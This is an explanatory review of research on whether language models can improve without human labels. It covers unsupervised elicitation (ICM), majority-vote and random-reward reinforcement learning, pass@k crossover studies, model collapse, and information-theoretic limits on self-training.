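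To test a task on which models are much better than people, Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man had written. Five hired annotators got 60% right on 100 test pairs. The model got about 80% with ICM labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse with the annotators' labels.

The model therefore beat the human annotators by 20 points, but its gain over its own starting ability was smaller. Plain prompting already gave about 65% in the original experiment. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reran the task and reports about 75% for plain prompting, perhaps because of different prompt formatting. By either figure, the model was better than the annotators before any labelling began. Human judgment doesn't set a ceiling on this kind of training, but what the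 model learned in pretraining may.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of where the missing supervision comes from, which supports the same conclusion. It defines the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model would give them in sequence, with each answer conditioned on the previous ones. ICM instead judges each label given all the others.

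The most coherent set of answers can leave out the most popular answer to every individual question. In one of their examples, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. It gives a 30% chance that the person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is the most likely sauce for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, but the chance of that combination is only 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair, even though it isn't the most likely sauce for either food alone. So taking account of how questions are related can correct a wrong majority answer to one of them.

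Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a learner that weighs coherence against how well its answers fit N correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2b + log₂ e.

Here b is the number of bits needed to write down all the correct answers, using the pretrained model's predictions to compress them. If δ is 5%, 2,560 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 60% when b is 100, but guarantee nothing when b is 1,000. The bound is useful only if the correct answers, as a set, are already fairly predictable from the pretrained model. It also requires some correct labels, and extending it to training with none relies on a conjecture.

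### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Wen and colleagues replaced those choices with labels from ICM. Using Claude 3 Haiku, they labelled 6,000 of nearly 400,000 comparisons from Anthropic's production data and trained an initial reward model on them. They used that model to label the rest, then trained the final reward model on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

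The team then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one. Both did much worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

This advantage shrank with a stronger model. In the revised version, Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, and the reward model trained on human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The two resulting assistants scored about the same overall, with the label-free one ahead on chat and safety and behind on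 mathematics and code. Human labels evidently provided information about the hard comparisons that ICM could not get from the model. ICM beat training on only 512 human labels by 6% on average, so it may be most useful where good labels are scarce.

People still influenced these assistants. They wrote the criterion "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the judges in both experiments were reward models that Anthropic had built for its own products. Wen and colleagues say in their summary of the work that people must still supply something like a task description, since ICM gives limited control over how the model behaves.

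They also list long inputs as a limitation, because the original method has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt. The revised version avoids this by splitting the dataset into parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the one left out. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to match.

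### Replications with simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success depends on its elaborate score. They began with prompts containing a few randomly labelled examples, which show the model the task's format but nothing about the right answers. These prompts alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between plain prompting and prompts with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels.

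A slightly better method uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next round's prompt, and repairs contradictions along the way. It recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning, using a small fraction of ICM's compute. In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the mentor of this follow-up project grew more sceptical that mutual predictability is what makes ICM work. Another person replicating the method thought that the consistency rules and naming the concept ("truthfulness", "helpfulness") in the prompt mattered much more.

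The replication also found flaws in the original tests. For TruthfulQA, the program used the correct answers to set its consistency rules, which required any two claims about a question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. If the model labelled one claim false with high confidence, the rules could therefore reveal the labels of other claims on which its confidence was low. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which leads Llama models to predict a number next and may have lowered the scores for plain prompting.

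ICM was hard to reproduce. With the original code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. Without correct labels, nobody could have known when to stop, which is also true of majority-vote training.

The result most relevant to a ceiling came from larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from roughly 2,000 examples to 30,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. The team did not run ICM at this size, so it might do better. But although ICM nearly matched correct labels on small datasets, that doesn't show the model had nothing left to learn from labels, because a couple of thousand may be enough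 for a model to learn what the task is but too few for it to learn much else.

The evidence for coherence is better on questions of opinion. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that ICM's labels did better than equally accurate but less coherent labels on all four datasets, by about eight points on two collections of survey questions. On one of those collections, the less coherent labels did no better than plain prompting. This is hard to reconcile with the success of random labels on Alpaca, unless the tasks differ in what the examples must convey. A model probably needs little help to recognise a helpful reply, but it can't infer whose opinions to predict unless the examples form a recognisable pattern.

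### When the most salient concept is the wrong one

ICM can find a concept only if it is salient, which roughly means that the model readily uses it to tell the examples apart. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They prompted the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model could recognise the word "sun", but it had no indication that the label depended on it.

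This failure is fairly harmless because the preference was arbitrary. It would be worse if the model had a true answer available but another concept fit the data more consistently. A widespread human misconception can be perfectly consistent, and Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit a very capable model's superhuman knowledge instead.

Several of the same researchers built tests for this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026). They studied the repeated-prompting method and several ways of reading a model's judgments from its internal activity, but not ICM. On GSM8K, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered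 accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that the damage depends on how noticeable the distraction is.

Naming the right concept in the prompt often failed to help. One dataset contained political claims labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception, which combined many different readings of the model's internal activity, did not solve the same problem on a dataset of online comments. When the prompt there asked about sexual explicitness, most methods still produced labels that matched toxicity about as well or better.

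The methods also had trouble when malicious examples were rare or absent in training. Canavan and colleagues trained them on sequences of computer commands, 99% or all of which were safe, then tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. None of the purely label-free methods ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time. With the larger Llama model, a simple classifier trained on correct labels for a much easier task did so 87% of the time. A few labels can evidently help even when they come from a different task.

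The methods also failed to identify questions without a factual answer. The team mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, hoping for high confidence on the mathematics and uncertainty on the politics, but the methods often assigned equal confidence to both. Canavan and colleagues add in their summary that repeated prompting eventually labelled every politically liberal statement as correct. Because those labels were coherent, a developer without correct answers to check them against would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

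## Whether the gains are new ability: random rewards and many-sample tests

Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels in a prompt can give much of the benefit of correctly labeled ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in training. When they rewarded a model by coin flip, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose almost three-quarters as much as when they rewarded correct answers. So a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to do anything new.

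### Training on coin flips

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that gained a lot from TTRL, for 300 steps. They kept the training questions and algorithm fixed and changed only the reward rule. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The final answer is right | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 points |
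| Wrong answers | The answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Format | The solution puts some answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

When rewards were random, any chance of reward from 0.1% to 70% eventually gave a gain of 15 to 20 points, while a chance of zero changed nothing.

The coin-flip run serves as a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. The majority vote gained 27.1 points, but the coin flip gained 21.4 with no information about the answers, so the vote can't be credited with the whole gain. The vote does seem to contribute something, since *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that random rewards did worse than the majority vote and two confidence-based rewards.

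Most other models did not improve with random rewards. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including Meta's Llama 3 and OLMo2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly helped. OLMo2 improved significantly only with rewards based on correct answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the wrong-answer and random rewards. TTRL often failed outside the Qwen family in their tests, so its headline results on Qwen are a poor guide to how well majority voting works for models in general.

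### What a random reward can change

It isn't obvious why a coin flip should have any consistent effect. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each question and pushes solution i up or down according to

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

With random rewards, training is as likely to penalise a solution as to reward it. Even if most of the rewarded solutions were right, that wouldn't explain why training helped, because most of the penalised ones would have been right too.

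Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of a fragment of text. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a fragment with a probability of 0.01 can't rise above 0.012. For a fragment with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but no probability can exceed 1, so the rule doesn't restrict its rise. The rule still stops it from falling below 0.72. Random updates therefore don't cancel out, and on average they reinforce whatever the model already does most. When the team removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though individual runs sometimes improved or got worse by chance.

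In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues make clipping the main explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability. Others disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a rival view that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models are harmed less by bad rewards.

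#### Code, prompts and answer format

If training amplifies existing habits, it helps only when the model has a good habit that it underuses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had one. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, then wrote the program's output itself as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.)

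Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the model's gain came from questions on which it switched from prose to code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the gain without training, adding 15.0 points. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Training on correct answers instead led the model to write more code at first, then less as its reasoning in prose became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something.

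Code doesn't fully explain the gains, though. When the team withheld rewards from every solution that contained code, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never writes code, on two kinds of reasoning task.

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should beat what better prompting achieves without training.

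Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, the markers that format a conversation, substantially lowered the base model's accuracy. The base model had not trained on that template, so much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from getting used to it. But random rewards still raised the Qwen base model's score in their replication and eventually lowered Llama's, so they looked for another cause.

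#### Test questions in the training data

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and its questions and solutions are on the web. To test whether the model had memorised them, Wu and colleagues gave it only the first part of each question. One prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7.

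When given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored zero on a benchmark released after the Qwen model. On the same test, Qwen completed 20% of AIME 2024 questions and none from AIME 2025. The gains in *Spurious Rewards* follow a similar pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. A general preference for writing code should have raised scores in both years.

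Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged its ability. They conclude that random rewards work by helping the model retrieve memorised answers. Their experiment doesn't fully exclude the habit explanation, because the model may have no underused habit for solving long arithmetic expressions that random rewards could amplify.

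*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised test questions can't explain its results. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of the model's general training on web text and one from just after it began training on higher-quality and task-focused data. Both versions then trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

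In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random fragments of text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The prompts contained no mathematics for the model to learn, so the instruction must have been enough to bring out something it had already learned.

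These best runs overstate the typical gain. In the first experiment, one run of the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Without correct answers, no one could have known which run to keep. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" as the highest *expected* score that permitted training can achieve within a budget, so under this definition the averages matter more than the best run.

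*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. But coin flips contain no information about which answers are right, so under any of these explanations the gain must come from what was already in the model or the prompt. The random-reward test therefore shows that a model can go far beyond its starting pass@1, the first meaning of initial capability, without learning anything new about the subject. The test can't rule out that a more informative reward would also teach the model something new.

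### What many samples show

Another approach is to sample the base model many times to see what it could already do. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each sample, the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives it about a 1% chance of at least one success in 10 samples, about 63% in 1,000, and nearly 100% in 10,000. Someone who tests the model once would probably conclude that it can't solve the problem.

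This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and after training it has a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

| Samples per question | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in models trained with correct answers or program tests. Other teams had released most of these models. The study covered mathematics, code and questions about images, using Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight Llama. The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points with 128 samples.

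The two models also solved largely the same questions. On AIME 2024, a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's successes, since Yue and colleagues found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions it solved.

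Some of their other results are less clear-cut. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and pass@256 changed little. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%, although a base score that high leaves little room for improvement. On a harder set of competition problems, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of them above the base model.

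Longer training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, pass@1 on the harder problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss, because the trained models still trailed the base model when sampled at a temperature high enough to match its entropy.

The many-sample test can detect new ability. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. But DeepSeek-R1 was a stronger model, and its solutions gave the Qwen model information from outside.

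Yue and colleagues attribute this to how the model explores. Language has so many possible outputs that a model samples almost entirely from what its pretraining made likely, and less likely outputs are usually nonsense that earns no reward. Even a valid solution seldom gets reinforced if it is rare. If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question correctly and samples 8 answers each time the question comes up in training, it finds a correct one less than 1% of the time. Training on other questions also changes the model's weights, which may make the correct answer even rarer.

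### ProRL and the studies since

ProRL (2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They used correct answers or automatic checks to score its attempts. On some tasks, the starting model never found a correct solution, however many samples they drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. They argue that earlier studies stopped training too early and relied too much on mathematics, which models practise heavily in pretraining.

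A change from no observed successes to 100% is much larger than the small differences Yue and colleagues found between algorithms. On some puzzles, the change might still be elicitation, if the starting model could work out the solution but not present it correctly. Training time alone can't explain the change, since Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on. ProRL also differed in its tasks and in its use of a KL penalty, measured from a reference model that the team periodically reset.

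*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It takes problems that the base model failed in all 256 samples and retests them after each pass through the training data. A noticeable fraction became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. But as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems, so the total it could solve could fall even as it learned to solve new ones. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

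Some of those problems would have counted as newly solved even without training. If the base model has a one-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each try, it fails all of its first 256 samples about 60% of the time, and then has a 40% chance of succeeding in another 256. So the number of newly solved problems means little unless it is compared with the number the base model newly solves in a second set of samples. The higher overall pass@256 is better evidence because it isn't limited to problems the base model failed at first.

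It also matters whether training makes a model fail at problems it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) looks at problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated sampling helps most. It tests a training method that preserves the model's ability to solve them, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing problems the base model could solve. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

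Researchers have also looked for new ability inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's final outputs but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both could be right, since they measure different things. A feature that becomes useful for reasoning during training may also have existed earlier in another role.

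Reinforcement learning with correct answers can probably enable a model to solve some problems that it previously couldn't solve in hundreds of samples. But in standard runs on mathematics, the model often becomes unable to solve about as many problems as it newly solves, and sometimes more.

### Why tests with correct answers matter for training without them

Yue and colleagues, ProRL and most of the later studies trained models with correct answers or automatic checks, so they don't directly test label-free training. But TTRL updates a model in much the same way, using the majority answer in place of the correct one. If training with correct answers often fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve, training with majority answers, which are noisier, will probably do no better.

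The positive results are harder to apply to self-improvement without labels. When a model finds the right answer once in a thousand samples, an outside checker can identify and reward it, but a majority vote rewards some other answer. ProRL's gains are therefore evidence about training with an outside checker, and provide little evidence about closed loops.

Gkountouras and colleagues' CANON may be an exception, since it raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 without labels. The test had only 30 questions, with 32 samples each, so the result is weak evidence that training added an ability the base model lacked. But it shows that label-free training need not reduce the range of problems a model solves.

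Random-reward and pass@k tests don't measure whether a model has exceeded the second meaning of initial capability, the accuracy of its starting majority vote. A model can exceed that accuracy without solving any problem whose right answer was missing from its original samples, by making right answers more common than the wrong ones that used to outnumber them.

### Tasks with many steps

Even if the base model's pass@k were a true ceiling, and training could only make rare successes common, there would still be a lot of room for improvement. In Yue and colleagues' tests on harder competition problems, the base model scored 10.2% at pass@1 and 69.1% at pass@256. The best pass@1 after training was 28.3%, which closed less than a third of that gap.

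The effect is much larger for tasks with several steps. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, and the model has an independent 1% chance on each. It completes the task with probability 0.01⁵, or once in ten billion tries. If training raises the chance on each step to 90%, that probability rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. For each step alone, this is ordinary sharpening, since the base model would almost certainly have got it right at least once in 1,000 samples. But no practical number of samples would have produced the complete solution.

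*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with correct answers lets models solve previously unsolvable problems by making them more reliable at what they can already do. The paper calls the exponential fall in success with the length of a solution the "Multiplicative Barrier", and concludes that this greater reliability gets models past it.

This works if something can reward the steps separately. At 1% per step, a model needs about 100 tries on average to succeed at one, so five steps take about 500 tries instead of ten billion. Training in stages can achieve the same thing. The model first practises problems that need only one of the steps, and once it reaches 90% on each, it solves the five-step problem often enough for training on the final result to work.

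If the only reward comes at the end of the whole task, and there are no easier problems to start with, the model will never produce a success to learn from. If it succeeds at each of four steps 90% of the time but at the fifth only once in a billion tries, improving on the first four won't help much, because it will still complete the task less than once in a billion tries. Longer tasks also require greater reliability at each step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time, unless it can detect and correct its mistakes.

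Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also exaggerate the gain, because the steps are often not independent. A good plan may make all five easier at once. The base model's chance on the whole task would then be much higher than one in ten billion, so the improvement would be smaller.

Without labels, the starting point matters even more. If the model gets a step right only 1% of the time, the right answer will usually lose a majority vote, so a closed loop would tend to make it rarer. But if the right answer to each step makes up 30% of the samples and every wrong answer makes up less, voting on each step could raise that share to 90%. The success rate on a ten-step task would then rise from about six in a million to 35%.

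So whether a model has passed its initial capability can depend on the size of the task being measured. In this example, the model doesn't pass its starting vote or its starting pass@k on any single step, but on the ten-step task it produces a result that a thousand samples from the base model would have had less than a 1% chance of producing. Pass@k tests directly address the third meaning of initial capability. For the fourth, whether any practical amount of sampling could have found the answer, they can only put an upper limit on the base model's chance of success.

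## Proofs that a system learning only from itself cannot gain

A proof could settle more than sampling tests can. The usual argument is that a system that takes in nothing from outside can't end with more than it had at the start. This is correct for a model that only copies its own outputs. But most self-training also selects among outputs, and the argument depends heavily on whether "more" means information or ability.

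### A model that copies itself

Suppose a model can output only "heads" or "tails", and it outputs "heads" 60% of the time. Developers collect 100 of its outputs and train the next model to match them. If 63 are "heads", the next model outputs "heads" 63% of the time, and its own outputs vary around 63%, with nothing to pull the figure back to 60%. If developers keep repeating this, a batch eventually comes out all "heads" or all "tails", and every later model can output only that word.

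Each batch matches its model on average, so the average over many such runs stays at 60%. This means that 60% of the runs end at always heads and 40% at always tails. Let D be the chance that two flips from the same model differ, which is 48% at the start. With N flips per round, its average after t rounds is

D_t = D_0 · (1 − 1/N)^t.

If N is 100, this falls to 17.6% after 100 rounds and 0.3% after 500. Larger batches slow the loss, and with unlimited flips the model would copy itself exactly and stay at 60%. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives exact results of this kind for models with any finite set of outputs. Copying either leaves such a model unchanged or makes its output less varied.

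Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the equivalent loss in larger generative models. Zenil reports that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original data first. This happens because a finite sample often misses a rare output, and a model that matches its sample exactly will then never produce that output again. Real networks give unseen text some probability, so the loss is more gradual.

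Later studies found that developers can avoid much of the collapse by keeping the original data and adding each round's output to it. In the coin example, suppose they keep an original set of 100 flips, 60 of them heads, and pool every later batch with it. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so it changes the model less. On average, the chance that two flips differ then stays at or above 47.6%, however many rounds follow. The model loses very little of what it learned from the original flips, though it still learns nothing new about the coin.

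### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory extends the argument to loops that do more than copy. The mutual information I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much learning B reduces one's uncertainty about A. The data-processing inequality applies when Y depends on W only through X. In that case,

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

Processing X cannot produce more information about W than X already contains. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in secret (W) and gives a report (X) that is right 90% of the time. The report contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. If a second person relays the report but misstates it 10% of the time, their version (Y) contains only 0.32 bits. A million essays based only on the original report would together contain at most 0.53 bits about the toss.

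In self-training, W is the state of the world and X is the starting model. If nobody adds data, informative questions or a checker, each later model depends on the world only through the model before it, so the weights can never contain more information about the world than they did at the start. The same limit applies to majority voting and any other way of selecting outputs, as long as the model does all the selecting.

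But the inequality limits the information in the weights, and a single answer conveys only part of that information. When a model's most common answer is right, its weights already give that answer the highest probability, even if most single answers are wrong. Sharpening then makes single answers right more often without adding information about the truth to the weights. The inequality therefore allows pass@1 to rise until single answers reflect everything that could be worked out from the starting weights, and nobody knows how much that is.

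### Zenil's argument and its revision

Zenil uses results like these to argue that an intelligence explosion can't come from language models training on their own output. In the first version of his paper, from January 2026, each model trains on a mixture

P′_t = α_t · P + (1 − α_t) · Q_t,

where P is the true distribution of data, Q_t is the current model's distribution, and α_t is the share of fresh real data. He claimed that collapse is inevitable for any architecture if α_t falls towards zero, as he thought a self-improving system's growing autonomy would require. The model's outputs would become less varied, and their average would wander away from the truth.

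The proof assumes that each model matches a finite sample of its training data, without preferring better outputs, and that the real data come from one fixed distribution. Even under these assumptions, the share of real data can fall to zero without stopping the model from approaching the truth, if it falls slowly enough that the sum of the shares grows without limit. If every model matches its mixture of real and generated data exactly, each round multiplies the remaining distance from the truth by 1 − α_t, where α_t is the share of real data in round t. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the distance remains after 99 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half always remains. Random errors can still build up if they stay the same size each round, so the number of samples matters too.

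Zenil accepts this in his revised version. He now writes that the total amount of correction, the sample size and the retention of old data determine what happens, and that not every self-training system collapses. In the January version, he also presented his preferred alternative, the Coding Theorem Method, as an escape from the data-processing inequality. The method runs large numbers of small programs and treats an output as more plausible when more of them produce it. He has withdrawn that claim and now presents the method as a way to search for explanations within the limit that the inequality sets.

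The remaining argument is that an intelligence explosion needs more than a model that can generate endless proposals for improving itself. It also needs a way to tell which proposals are improvements. If the model that judges the proposals learns from the same outputs as the one that generates them, the two may come to agree without either getting better. Zenil argues that open-ended improvement requires what he calls symbolic model synthesis. In this process, the system builds explicit candidate explanations, such as programs, equations or causal models, works out what they predict, and tests the predictions against something it doesn't control. He allows that a neural network could learn to do all this internally.

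In a small experiment, learners tried to identify hidden programs from the sequences they generated, in 48 cases where the first observations fitted several programs. Every learner stayed consistent with the evidence it had accepted, but the one that trained on its own predictions finished with only 53.8% accuracy on outside tests and found the right program in 2.1% of cases. Checking randomly chosen predictions against the truth raised these figures to 99.0% and 87.5%. Using the candidate programs to choose which predictions to check raised both to 100% and cut the average time to find the right program from 7.25 rounds to 5.04. Outside evidence therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy, while the guided search mostly saved time. These results support the need for an outside check more strongly than the need for symbolic models.

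Zenil acknowledges that his equations describe simplified loops rather than the training of a leading model, and that they give no date or probability for an intelligence explosion. He also says it would count against his argument if a system kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify while learning only by matching distributions, without independent tests or anything equivalent to building mechanisms.

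### When a loop stops producing anything new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, try to measure in practice when self-training runs out of new material. After each round, they train a small language model on the data from that round. They then measure how much harder it is for this model to predict the next round's data than the data it trained on. They call the difference the learnable information gain. If the small model fits the old data exactly, the gain equals

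C_t = KL(P_t ‖ P_{t−1}) + H(P_t) − H(P_{t−1}),

where P_t is the distribution of round t's data, H is entropy, and KL is the divergence that appeared earlier as a training penalty.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the measure on R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, using a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. The gain reached zero in round 3 of 15. Accuracy peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level for several rounds, and began to decline in round 9. Four other warning signs, including the model's entropy and the variety of its wording, fluctuated without giving a clear signal. The researchers therefore propose stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. This rule can be applied without correct answers, so it would help with deciding when to stop, which was a problem for both majority voting and ICM.

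The measure tracks novelty, though, which is not the same as knowledge. If the coin model moves from 60% heads to 50% by chance, its gain is 0.06 bits, although it has learned nothing. If it moves from 60% to always heads, its gain is −0.23 bits, even if "heads" is the correct answer. So pure sharpening can improve a model while the measure is negative, and noise can make the measure positive. The R-Zero result is useful evidence of when one kind of loop stalls, but it doesn't prove that every loop must stall.

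### What selection can bring out

Selection allows improvement because a model can assign a high probability to a good answer and still not find it easily. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a 6% chance. After B, one continuation has a 90% chance, so that complete answer has a 36% chance. Choosing the most probable word at each step produces an answer that starts with A and has a 6% chance, although the model's most probable complete answer starts with B.

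Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, base a formal theory of sharpening on this difference. Checking how probable an answer is takes little work, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. They describe self-improvement as doing that search once, during training, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the search only makes accessible what the model already contained.

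Let y*(x) be the base model's most probable complete answer to question x. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. How much sampling this takes depends on the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = average over questions of 1/π_base(y*(x) | x),

where π_base is the base model's probability. This is the average number of samples needed before the most probable answer first appears. If that answer has a 10% chance on half the questions and a 0.1% chance on the other half, the coefficient is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. The hard questions account for nearly all of it.

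One of their methods draws many answers to each question, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on these. It succeeds with a total number of samples of order

C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ·ε²),

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce and ρ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the fraction of questions on which the model may fail therefore takes four times as many samples. In the worst case, no method that uses a fixed number of base-model samples per question can do much better. Adjusting the number to the question can reduce the ε² to ε. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can also avoid the dependence on coverage if the set of possible models has enough structure.

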